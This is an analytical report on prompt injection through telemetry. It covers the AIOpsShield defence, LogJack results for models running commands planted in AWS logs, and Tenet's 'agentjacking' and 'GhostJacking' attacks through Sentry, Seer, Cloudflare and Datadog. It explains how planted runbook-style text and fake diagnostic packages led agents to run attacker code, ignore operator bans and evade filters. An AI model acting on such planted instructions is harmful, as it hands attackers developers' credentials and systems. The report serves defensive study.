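Another test checked whether the agent could still do its job with AIOpsShield in place. With no attack under way, Flash with GPT-4.1 attempted 12 AIOpsLab tasks, three times each with AIOpsShield and three times each without. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

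*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises these results as showing that sanitisation blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. This is accurate, but the test conditions favoured the defence in several ways.

### What the defence depends on

AIOpsShield cleans only records that match a template. If the setup misses a field, a visitor's text in that field reaches the agent unchanged. For complete coverage, the setup must trigger every kind of record that can contain such text, and some may be hard to trigger. For example, if the lamp shop prints invoices overnight and logs the customer's name when one fails, a quick test of the website would never produce that entry. An attacker could put the planted text in an account name and wait for an invoice to fail to print.

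Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because they know the source code and can add any fields the crawler misses. That knowledge helps, but defenders still have to find every such field, because an attacker needs only one that they overlooked. A new release of the application can also add error messages. Most of the setup is automatic, so a company could repeat it with each release. If it didn't, the defence would probably weaken over time.

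The repeated attacks are a weak test of coverage because AIOpsShield finds the fields it needs to clean using the same crawler and fuzzer that the attack uses to fill them. The result shows that the templates work on fields these tools can find, but not how many fields the tools miss. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and looked for missed fields.

Such an attacker might also try to defeat a template. A template has to mark where the visitor's text ends and the application's wording resumes. If the visitor's text imitates that wording, a carelessly written template could stop too early and leave the rest of the visitor's text exposed. The researchers instructed the model to guard against this, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee the templates are correct for every input, and they suggest checking them manually. Their three test applications needed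 228 templates, so manual checks could be a lot of work for a large company.

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may not fully clean any telemetry that lacks a regular structure for a template to capture, although they found none in their tests. Error reports could be a common example, since the variable values in some can contain almost anything.

The attacker can also influence telemetry without writing any words, by choosing which pages fail and how often. AIOpsShield rightly leaves the failure counts alone, since the agent needs them. A misleading pattern of failures might lead the agent to suspect the wrong service, but it gives the attacker far less control than planted text because it can't name a particular fix. AIOpsShield also doesn't protect against text planted outside telemetry, such as in one of the agent's tools.

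### When the visitor's text is the evidence

AIOpsShield also relies on visitors' text being of little use for diagnosis. The test on ordinary tasks supports this less well than the scores suggest. All 12 tasks involved either a wrongly configured port or a missing database user. Both are setup mistakes that nothing a visitor typed would help to explain. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time, with and without the defence, so those tasks could not have revealed any harm from the defence.

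Other faults do depend on what a visitor sent. If a customer of the lamp shop enters the word "two" as a quantity and the basket fails, the failure is due to that word. An agent that sees only the label "Quantity 3" would know where the code failed but would have to guess why. Similarly, if a page failed only in one version of a browser, the labels would show that the failures had a browser in common, but not which one.

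The conflict is sharper in security work because browser identifiers, web addresses and attempted user names can contain both evidence of an intrusion and instructions to the model (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026, *Poisoning the Watchtower*). An agent that never sees those fields can't be misled by them, but it may also miss the intrusion. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on security agents too, but their defence would probably lose more of its value there than the attack would.

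An operations team could give the agent labels instead of the original log text and have an engineer look up the text when a diagnosis depends on it. This would keep text written by outsiders away from the model, but it would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Sanitisation can also be one protection among several. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends that operations agents treat telemetry as data, separate from instructions. Its other safeguards include minimal permissions, approval, and the ability to undo a change. In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini advised companies to isolate the agent's actions and have a person confirm any with high stakes. It is uncertain how much that confirmation would help against this attack. The researchers designed the harmful fixes to look reasonable to an engineer, and the agents sometimes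 added accurate details that made them more convincing, but the study didn't test whether engineers would accept them.

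## How often models run commands planted in cloud logs

In the AIOpsLab trials, an attack counted as successful once the agent proposed a harmful fix, even if no one carried it out. LogJack, a benchmark by the independent researcher Shah, measures how often an agent issues the harmful command itself. It gives the agent tools for running commands and a log containing a planted command, then records what the agent tries to run. In April 2026, Shah tested eight models from seven developers. With identical logs and instructions, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

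### The log items

LogJack has 42 items, of which 32 contain an attack and 10 are harmless controls. Shah stored them as real records on AWS, surrounded by realistic material. Seventeen are application logs in CloudWatch, AWS's logging service. Eight are error reports in Parameter Store, where companies keep settings, and another eight are messages from the automated process that builds and releases software. Six come from Lambda, which runs small programs on request, and three are CloudTrail audit events.

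In one attack, a log entry contains an authentication service's error about a missing permission. The entry refers to a numbered operating procedure and includes a command that would grant broad powers to the identity used by the company's live software. Another attack uses an incident report that attributes a payments program's crash to a damaged software library and recommends downloading a replacement from the attacker's site. Other attacks try to copy data out, change settings or create new resources. Six attempt remote code execution, which means getting a machine to run the attacker's code.

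The attacks also differ in how well they blend in. Obvious attacks are written as explicit overrides of the system's rules. Disguised ones imitate a runbook, the written procedure that engineers follow during an incident. Obfuscated ones split the command across several lines or bury it in structured data.

### Two ways of counting

The agent had three tools for reading records and two that accepted any AWS or shell command. The test software intercepted every command without running it. It classed a command as dangerous if it matched a list of patterns, which covered changes to permissions or network rules, access to credentials, deletions and similar actions. Each conversation ended at the first dangerous command or after eight turns.

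Shah's "hijack rate" is the share of trials in which the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. It excludes trials in which the agent changed a detail of the planted command or issued a different dangerous command first. The "influence rate" is the share of trials with any dangerous command. It includes altered versions of the planted command, but also commands that the agent might have issued without an attack. The harmless controls help to separate these two cases.

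Each model saw every item five times under each of three sets of instructions, which made 160 attack trials and 50 harmless trials per model for each set.

### Results when the agent could make repairs

The main instructions described the agent as a cloud debugging assistant that could run commands to investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Planted command, word for word | Any dangerous command, attack logs | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
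|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The attacks clearly made most of the models more likely to issue dangerous commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro issued one in 2% of harmless trials and 88.1% of attack trials. Devstral and Kimi each did so in roughly half of the attack trials and almost never on harmless logs. Both look fairly safe by the word-for-word measure, which understates their risk because a reworded command can do as much damage as the original.

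Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs (9 of 50 trials) than on attack logs (25 of 160), so its influence rate shows no effect from the attacks. But in 14 of those 25 attack trials, it issued the planted command word for word. The attacks seem to have changed which dangerous commands Opus issued without making it issue them more often. Opus may also have become more careful once it noticed something suspicious, which would have offset some of the attacks' effect.

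Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite pattern. It never issued a planted command word for word, but it issued dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack trials and none on harmless logs. Shah describes these as investigation and repair commands that the model came up with itself under the influence of the planted text. The difference between the attack trials and the harmless logs suggests that the planted text did affect Sonnet, although some of the 31 may have been reasonable steps that happened to match a pattern on Shah's list.

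Llama's 44% on harmless logs is a problem even if nobody attacks. Some of the controls are reports of resolved incidents that still list the repair steps engineers completed. Shah included them to test whether models would repeat old repairs. An agent that does this at the lamp shop could find last month's note about opening a network port during an emergency and reopen the port.

Disguised attacks often worked where obvious ones failed. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five trials, but issued the planted command in all five trials of a disguised attack that cited an operating procedure. Devstral's stated reason for a permissions change was that "the resolution is documented in the logs". An engineer might also cite a runbook to justify a change, but would normally look it up in the company's own documents.

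Six of the eight models also issued commands that would have run an attacker's code. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in 29 of 30 trials, GPT-4o in 22 and Devstral in 15. Neither Claude model did so under any instructions.

### Telling the agent only to report

In the second set of instructions, Shah also asked the agent to investigate and report its findings, and told it not to carry out any fixes. Word-for-word execution of the planted command fell to 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.6% for both Opus 4.6 and Qwen, and zero for every other model except Llama, which still issued the command in 30% of trials.

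Most of these models, then, usually followed a short ban from the operator rather than a command in a log. Llama's result shows why the ban can't replace a restriction on the tools. With the ban in place, Llama issued no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so it could follow the instruction. Planted text led it to break the ban in 48 of 160 trials, which was possible because it still had the tools.

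The low numbers also cover only what the agent tried to run, not whether its report recommended the planted fix to an engineer.

A third set of instructions told the agent that it must use its tools and carry out any fix it identified. An operations team that wants faster repairs might well write instructions like these. On the six remote code execution items, they raised the number of trials in which GPT-4o ran the planted commands from 22 to 28 out of 30, and Kimi's from 5 to 9. Llama's fell from 29 to 19, which Shah doesn't explain.

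### Recognising an attack and resisting it

Shah also counted how often each model recognised a planted instruction. Opus 4.6 did so in 80% of attack trials and Sonnet 4.6 in 71.9%. Kimi was next at 21%, and Llama never recognised one. Shah concludes that detection and resistance are separate abilities, because both Claude models detected most attacks but still issued dangerous commands in some trials.

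The totals don't quite prove that the models issued dangerous commands in trials where they recognised the attack. Sonnet recognised the attack in 115 of 160 trials and issued a dangerous command in 31. Those add up to only 146, so the two groups might not overlap, and Sonnet may have issued dangerous commands only when it noticed nothing wrong. The same is true of Opus.

One of Shah's examples is better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the most conspicuous part of the attack, the web address where the command would have sent data. It then issued the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a live system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". The model may have kept the rest because it looked like an ordinary repair.

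An agent that warns about an attack may still have acted on the system, so an operations team needs to check what the agent did after it noticed the attack.

### Input filters

Shah also ran the logs through four prompt injection filters. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attacks, an obvious one worded as a system override. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and also flagged a harmless item. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails could not have caught any because it doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return.

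The filters did detect the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made the text look routine. A filter that checked each field separately might therefore do better, though Shah didn't test one. It would probably raise more false alarms on fields that normally contain commands, such as the output of a software build.

Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that bypasses of its safety filters were out of scope for its reward programme "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Shah also filed a report with Microsoft.

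A filter that catches planted text can also stop an agent from doing its job. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a filter that discards any email or document it flags. During one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than a rival defence, but it also discarded data the agent needed, and the agent completed only 16.19% of users' tasks. During an outage, a filter like this might discard the log entry that records the fault.

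### How far to trust the percentages

Shah created LogJack alone, writing the attacks, labelling their difficulty and choosing the patterns that counted as dangerous. Shah acknowledges that the scoring is brittle and that nobody validated the patterns. Pattern matching can miss an unusual dangerous command or flag a sensible one. The figures for commands run word for word are less prone to these errors, because the planted command is known in advance.

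The margins of error are also too narrow. Shah treats the 160 attack trials as independent, but they come from only 32 texts, and GPT-4o's results suggest that a model often reacts the same way each time it reads the same text. Shah's interval for Sonnet's 0% runs up to 2.3%, but would run up to about 11% if each text counted only once. Another test gave Sonnet 4.6 a different result.

The repetition also weakens the evidence that the attacks influenced Sonnet. Suppose Sonnet always reacted to a given text the same way, and 19.4% of all texts, harmless or not, led it to issue a dangerous command. There would then be about a 12% chance that none of ten harmless texts led to one. The gaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are too large to plausibly be due to chance.

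Shah gave the agents tools that accepted any command, and describes the results as an upper bound on the harm to products with narrower tools. The test may understate the danger in other respects, because Shah wrote a fixed set of attacks, whereas a determined attacker would adjust them to each model.

LogJack also assumes that the planted text has already reached the log. Shah argues that this is easy, which is convincing for a short command in an application log but less so for a complete incident report in Parameter Store, where a website visitor normally couldn't write. And because the test software intercepted the commands, the trials don't show whether a real agent's permissions would have allowed them. If AWS refused an agent's request to expand an identity's permissions, the request wouldn't give an intruder any further access.

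### Injection resistance in newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the models Shah tested, and their newer ones resist prompt injection better in general tests. The most widely used outside benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, and uses attacks from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which people tried to make agents do something harmful without the user noticing.

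The benchmark estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in 15 attempts. Developers publish some of the results in system cards, which are safety reports for new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. According to VentureBeat, Google published no figure for injection resistance when it launched Gemini 3, but Gray Swan has since published its own results for Gemini 4. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report these results along with the worst ones.

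| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

Small differences in this table mean little because the figures come from different rounds of testing. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large for differences between test rounds to explain. Nvidia's Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. This could appeal to a company building its own debugging agent, especially if its logs are confidential.

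The latest versions of Claude and GPT are probably close to these figures, though the evidence is less direct. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tracker places Anthropic's models just behind the two Gemini models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed it had adjusted how GPT-6.2 Astra refuses high-risk requests after finding weaker resistance to jailbreaks. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, so this doesn't show that planted text works better on the new model, but it is a reason not to assume that the model kept every safety gain of GPT-6 Astra.

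Compared with earlier Claude models, Claude Fable 5.2 more often voices suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If a model is more cautious when it suspects a test, its scores on injection tests could overstate how well it resists planted commands in real use.

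Some security vendors report much worse results with attacks of their own. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models on 147 hostile workplace scenarios, and every model failed most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon during long business tasks. Both publishers have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but their results suggest that a score of 2% on one collection of attacks may not hold for others.

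Anthropic's figure for the success rate of a single attempt on Opus 5 is 0.2%. Even that rate may be enough for an attacker with many targets. If it held for text planted in logs, and a thousand agents each read one planted entry, the attacker could expect about two successes.

### Whether these tests cover telemetry

Gray Swan's benchmark covers coding, computer use and other tool use. Dziemian and colleagues give emails, documents and code repositories as examples of outside material that agents process, and the US standards agency NIST adds websites in its account of the same competition. Neither source lists logs as an example. Some test items in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* may involve logs, but Gray Swan keeps the items private so that developers can't train on them.

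Opus 4.6's perfect score in one coding test didn't carry over to other settings. According to Superalign, which reproduces figures from Anthropic's system card, the model resisted all injections in that test, where it had terminal tools, even after 200 attempts and without extra safeguards. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. In LogJack, where it also had command-line tools, it issued the planted command in 8.8% of trials. The tests used different attacks, so the logs may not explain the difference.

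The attacks also differ in how far they depart from the user's request. OpenAI defines indirect injection as hostile content meant to redirect an agent beyond that request. Many of LogJack's disguised attacks stay close to the request, because the engineer wants the error fixed and the planted text offers a fix. The false explanations in the AIOpsLab trials stayed closer still, and they worked where ordinary injection phrases failed. A model that becomes very good at noticing a change of task could still be easy to mislead about the cause of an outage.

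Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions, iAfrica reports. Log entries may also suit this method, because such a passage would look odd in an email but normal in a stack trace, the list of program steps that software records when it fails.

More training against injection won't necessarily close the gap. Help Net Security describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks found by an automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 found by a different tool. The copy trained on the larger set did worse against new attacks, which at their most effective hijacked it in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers think many of the 7,132 attacks were rewordings of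 a few tricks. If so, a model trained on thousands of hostile emails could still be unprepared for a false runbook in a log.

The same researchers had more success when they trained the model to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. Ready-made attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on a public test of everyday tasks. The check suits an email assistant, because a user who asks for a summary of the inbox hasn't asked to forward a file to a stranger. It would probably help a debugging agent less, because a repair command planted in a log appears to do what the engineer asked for.

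## Sentry: from a false error report to a developer's machine

LogJack's test software intercepted every dangerous command before it could run. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026) reports that in June 2026, coding agents outside the laboratory actually ran a planted command. Tenet, a start-up that sells protection for AI agents, sent false error reports to the error-monitoring service Sentry, using keys that anyone can copy from a website. When developers asked their coding agents to deal with open errors, the agents read the false reports and ran Tenet's code with the developers' access. Tenet named the attack "agentjacking".

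### Why strangers can file error reports

An error report has to come from where the error happened, which for a website is often a visitor's browser. If the lamp shop's basket breaks in one version of Firefox, the shop's servers may not detect the failure, because they sent the page correctly and the fault occurred on the visitor's laptop. The page therefore includes a small program that reports the failure to the shop's Sentry account.

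That program needs a public ingest key so that Sentry can match the report to a customer. Sentry calls its version a Data Source Name, or DSN. The key can't be secret, because the browser needs it and anyone can read the code a browser receives. The shop can't require visitors to log in first, because it also wants reports from people without accounts, including those who hit an error while trying to create one.

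Sentry protects its customers by making the key write-only. The blog essay *Agentjacking* (2026) points out that Sentry's documentation describes the key as safe to put in a website's code.

This arrangement was reasonable while only people read the reports. A prankster could fill the shop's account with junk, wasting time and perhaps money. A false report could also mislead a developer, but the developer would normally look for the broken line of code and might well wonder why an error message recommended installing software.

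A coding agent can read the report and run the recommended software within a minute. The key gives a stranger no more access to Sentry than it did before coding agents, but the stranger's text now reaches a program that can run commands.

### The attack in June

Tenet researchers Ron Bobrov, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran devised the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). An attacker first finds a company's key, for example on the company's website, in public code on GitHub, or through a search engine that indexes web servers.

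The attacker then uses the key to report an error that never happened, with an invented message, stack trace and list of events leading up to the failure. Sentry processes it like any other report.

Tenet wrote its planted text in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, tables and blocks of code, and put it in the report's message and in the names of some of the surrounding fields. When Sentry's MCP server passed the report to a coding agent, the text looked like part of Sentry's own template and included a section that appeared to give the resolution. Log forging and Tenable's attack on Gemini relied on similar imitation.

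The false report had no effect until a developer asked the agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent then fetched the report and ran the diagnostic tool recommended in it, instead of looking for a fault in the source code. This downloaded a package that Tenet had placed on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and ran it with the developer's permissions. The developer saw only harmless-looking diagnostics, according to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*.

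Sentry's connector only returned text, but the coding agent already had a command line, which it needs for ordinary programming. A security reviewer who looked only at the connector would have seen a tool for reading error reports and might have approved it without asking what else the agent could do.

This attack is lateral movement in the strict sense. The attacker starts with the ability to file error reports about a public website and ends up running code on a developer's machine that strangers normally can't connect to. Neither Tenable's demonstration nor the AIOpsLab trials went that far.

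### What the package could reach and what it sent back

Developers' machines tend to hold keys to many other systems. Tenet Security says the things an attacker can reach through one false report include AWS keys, GitHub tokens, Sentry tokens, the addresses of private code repositories and the developer's identity. Many of the keys are in environment variables, settings that programs read when they start. Propelex's *Every Step Was Authorized* (2026) adds tokens for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their software across clusters of machines.

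At the lamp shop, a stolen GitHub token might let an attacker read the shop's private code, or change it if the developer had permission to. A stolen AWS key might give access to the customer database. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports Tenet's warning that an attacker could then steal credentials from build and release systems, compromise cloud infrastructure and secure lasting access. Each of these would be a further move into another system, but Tenet described them as possibilities and didn't report carrying them out.

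Tenet says it took much less data than it could have. According to VPNCentral, Tenet said it collected "scoped metadata" and no secrets, and that its traffic carried headers identifying it as part of responsible disclosure. *Agentjacking* says the package looked for the configuration files of AWS, npm and Docker (a tool for packaging software) and reported to Tenet's server whether credential files existed.

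Neither account lists everything the package sent, so it isn't clear whether developers' names or private repository addresses left the machines. The test is still good evidence of access, because a program running as the developer can usually read the files it finds. A criminal would have needed only a slightly different package to read them.

### Counting the exposed and the hijacked

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that it considered open to false reports. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) reports that 71 of them had websites among the million most popular in the Tranco ranking. Most of the 2,388 may not have been vulnerable to the full attack, which also required somebody there to use a coding agent that was connected to Sentry and could run commands. However, the count includes only the organisations that Tenet's search found, and any website that uses Sentry in the normal way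 publishes such a key.

The other two figures are harder to interpret. Tenet's post refers to more than 100 agents that acted on false errors "in controlled testing". Hackread's *Agentjacking* instead reports agents at more than 100 organisations, and TechSpective (2026) gives the same version alongside an interview with Tenet's chief executive. Several reports give a success rate of 85%, but they differ on what it measures.

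| Account | What the 85% is a share of | What "more than 100" counts |
|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | Injected errors, across several coding agents | Organisations tested |
| *Agentjacking* | Attempted attacks | Copies of coding agents tested |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Tests across the most popular agents | Real-world targets where the attack worked |
| Callahan | Tests on Claude Code alone | Agents that acted, over several rounds of testing |

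The differences affect the totals. If Tenet tested about 100 agents, about 85 ran the code. If 100 agents ran the code and the 85% figure comes from the same tests, Tenet must have made nearly 120 attempts. None of the four accounts gives the number of attempts.

The 85% is more likely to be a share of the times an agent read a false report than a share of all the false reports Tenet sent to outside companies. The second reading is very unlikely because it would require almost every one of those companies to have had an agent reading its Sentry errors during the test.

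Tenet would have had trouble counting those occasions from outside. Its package contacted Tenet's server only when it ran, so if an agent read the report and ignored it, the server received nothing. To count refusals, Tenet needed either the companies' cooperation or agents of its own. The rate may therefore come from tests that Tenet ran on its own machines, with the outside companies supplying only the count of successes. This would fit Callahan's version best, although Callahan's article is a secondary account and doesn't explain how Tenet got the figure.

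### Whether the companies agreed

In many countries, running a program on somebody else's computer without permission can be a crime, even if the program does no damage. In its research summary, Tenet calls the testing controlled and says that it breached nothing and used only Sentry's public interfaces. That describes how the false reports got into Sentry, but the package then ran on machines that belonged to neither company, and the summary doesn't say whether their owners had agreed.

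Propelex, which sells security services, describes the companies as "consenting" but doesn't say how or when they consented. The Hacker News, Hackread and Infosecurity Magazine report the tests without mentioning consent. The disclosure headers don't show whether the companies consented, because a careful tester might add them with or without permission. They would be most useful to a security team that hadn't expected the traffic and wanted to know who sent it.

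Tenet also wrote that its work showed how easily agents "can be hijacked in the wild", but it is unclear how Tenet authorised the tests. If the companies had volunteered, they may have set up their agents for the test or known what to expect, which would make the results weaker evidence about ordinary use. Results from companies that hadn't volunteered would be more realistic, but Tenet would have run its code on strangers' machines without asking.

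### The agents and their instructions

Tenet tested Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Hackread reports that the attack worked on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. The pipelines are a particular worry because they often run unattended, so an odd command may go unnoticed.

Hackread and Infosecurity Magazine name the products but not the models inside them. The models in LogJack differed so widely that an average across three products is a poor guide to any one of them.

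According to Callahan, Tenet also gave agents detailed standing instructions to ignore untrusted data, but they ran the planted command anyway. Shah's ban on repairs worked much better with most of the models in LogJack. The tests are too different to compare directly, but one likely reason is that the ban applies whatever the log contains. An instruction to ignore untrusted data leaves the agent to decide which data is untrusted, and Tenet had made its text look like guidance from Sentry.

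Propelex attributes the failed 15% of attacks to agents that stopped to ask for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. If so, a setting protected those developers, and the agents may not have recognised any of the false reports. The success rate would then depend heavily on how developers configure their agents. A company that required approval for every command would give its developers a chance to stop each attack, though some would probably approve the command anyway.

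### Seer repeats the planted fix

On 9 August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, Tenet presented a version of the attack that passes through two agents. The additional agent is Seer, which Sentry built to analyse errors for its customers. The same talk also covered attacks through the network company Cloudflare and the monitoring company Datadog.

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the sequence. A developer's coding agent, such as Cursor, queries Sentry's connector about an error. Seer reads the false report and writes an analysis that includes the attacker's resolution as its own finding. The coding agent accepts the analysis and runs the attacker's package.

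In the June attack, the planted text was disguised, but it arrived in fields that outsiders can write to, so a careful programmer could have marked those fields as untrusted before the agent read them. Marking the fields is no longer enough once Seer, Sentry's own agent, has read the report. Suppose a stranger reports a fault in the lamp shop's basket, blames a damaged component and recommends a repair tool. Seer's analysis might then state that the component is damaged and that the developer should run the tool. It would be accurate to label those sentences as Seer's work, but the label would not show that the only evidence for them was a message from a stranger.

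The rewriting could also defeat some simple defences. A coding agent told to distrust error messages might still accept an analysis from Sentry. A filter that looks for known hostile wording may miss a paraphrase. A developer who compared the error report with Seer's analysis would find that they agreed, and could mistake this for confirmation when the analysis only repeats the report's claim.

Sentry could label everything that Seer writes after reading outside text. But most error reports contain some outside text, so nearly every analysis would carry the label, and developers would soon stop noticing it. The label would be more useful to a program that enforced a rule, for example that an agent may not use labelled text to choose which command to run.

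*Agentjacking* outlines CaMeL, a research prototype that Google DeepMind proposed in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and plans which tools to use, while another reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. A conventional program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before any action. The design is an awkward fit for debugging because the planning model can hardly choose a repair before anyone has read the error. According to the essay, no mainstream agent framework has adopted CaMeL.

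Tenet's researchers called the step from Seer to the coding agent "agent-to-agent lateral movement". The phrase slightly overstates Seer's role, because Seer didn't use any access of its own to get into the developer's machine. As in the June version, the attack ended with the coding agent running a package. Seer lent credibility to the advice, which could matter a great deal if a coding agent refused advice from a raw error report but followed it from Seer. SC Media and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* give no success rate for the Seer route, so it isn't clear how much difference Seer made.

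### Sentry's answer

Tenet reported the first attack to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged it the same day and turned on a service-wide filter that blocks one specific string from Tenet's planted text. It declined to make a deeper change and called the problem "technically not defensible". Vaughan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, writes that Sentry's engineers meant it could not be defended against at the point where reports arrive, and that they left the underlying problem to the companies that make models and agents. According to the blog essay, Tenet was still the only source for this exchange in mid-June.

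The filter would have stopped anyone who copied Tenet's text exactly, but an attacker could get past it by changing the wording. It isn't known whether anyone has. Tenet's August talk doesn't settle this, because Tenet may have done the work before the filter was in place. The company had reported those findings to Sentry in June too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*.

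Sentry has a strong case that it can't reliably separate false reports from real ones as they arrive. A real browser and an attacker use the same key, and both may send strange text, since strange text often causes the error being reported. If Sentry rejected everything that looked like technical advice, it would also discard genuine error messages, many of which include advice on what to try next.

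The case is weaker for what Sentry does with a report afterwards. Its MCP server could strip the formatting from outside text, so that a message couldn't pass for part of Sentry's template. Sentry could also forbid Seer, its own product, to repeat commands that appear only in a stranger's message. Neither measure would stop a well-written false explanation, which fooled the agents in the AIOpsLab trials without being disguised as a tool's own text. But they would remove the apparent endorsement from Sentry that both versions of Tenet's attack relied on.

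VPNCentral notes that Sentry describes its MCP server as a tool for coding agents with a human in the loop. This helps explain Sentry's position, since a person who reviews each command can catch what the platform lets through. A company that runs the agent in an unattended pipeline does not have that protection.

### Tenet's case for control at run time

Tenet argues that a company can only catch the attack at run time, when the agent is about to act, because the company has allowed every earlier step. Sentry accepts reports from anyone with the key, the agent may read them, and the developer may install packages. Security software that looks for forbidden actions therefore has little to find. A program that monitors the agent could detect that the developer asked for a bug fix and that the agent is about to run an unknown package recommended in an error message.

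Tenet sells this kind of control. It launched its commercial product on 17 June 2026, two weeks after it contacted Sentry and during the publicity about the attack. The product simulates an agent's likely next moves and steps in if they look risky, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026). The company raised $6 million in seed funding, according to SecurityWeek's *Tenet Security Emerges From Stealth With $6 Million Seed Funding*.

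This interest is a reason to be cautious about the 85%, which comes only from Tenet, and about the claim in Tenet's post that the attack is "invisible to every security control". The interest is no reason to doubt that the attack works, because the attack depends on documented features of Sentry and on a weakness that other researchers have found in many models.

Tenet's own advice contradicts that claim. In August, the company said blocking outbound network access by default would be enough to stop both the attacker's download and the data leak. It also offers agent-jackstop, a free set of protective settings for Cursor and Claude Code. According to SC Media, these settings block network access by default, require a person to approve any command and prevent the agent's commands from reading credentials. These are ordinary restrictions that don't depend on predicting what an agent will do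 next.

Tenet nevertheless says that "sandboxes and prompt hardening are not enough". A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can use. It would probably have stopped Tenet's package, but a planted command can do damage without downloading anything, for example by changing the code that the developer is about to publish. Human approval has limits too, because a developer who approves dozens of commands a day may stop reading them and could easily approve a planted command that looks like a normal repair.

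## Cloudflare and Datadog: log entries that change other systems

Tenet's DEF CON talk in August 2026 covered two attacks besides the one on Sentry's Seer, and the company called all three GhostJacking. In one, a request that Cloudflare's firewall had blocked led an agent to redirect a company's web and email traffic. In the other, a false alert sent to Datadog led an agent to run the attacker's program.

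### From a refused request to a redirected website

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. Its web application firewall inspects each request and blocks those that look like attacks. It logs the blocked requests so analysts can see who is probing the site and check whether the firewall has blocked any real customers.

The attacker sends a request that the firewall will refuse, with planted text in the browser identifier. Cloudflare returns a 403 (forbidden) error and copies the identifier into its log word for word. TechSpective lists Cloudflare among the companies that use a public write key, but in SC Media's more detailed account, the attacker only has to trigger the 403 error.

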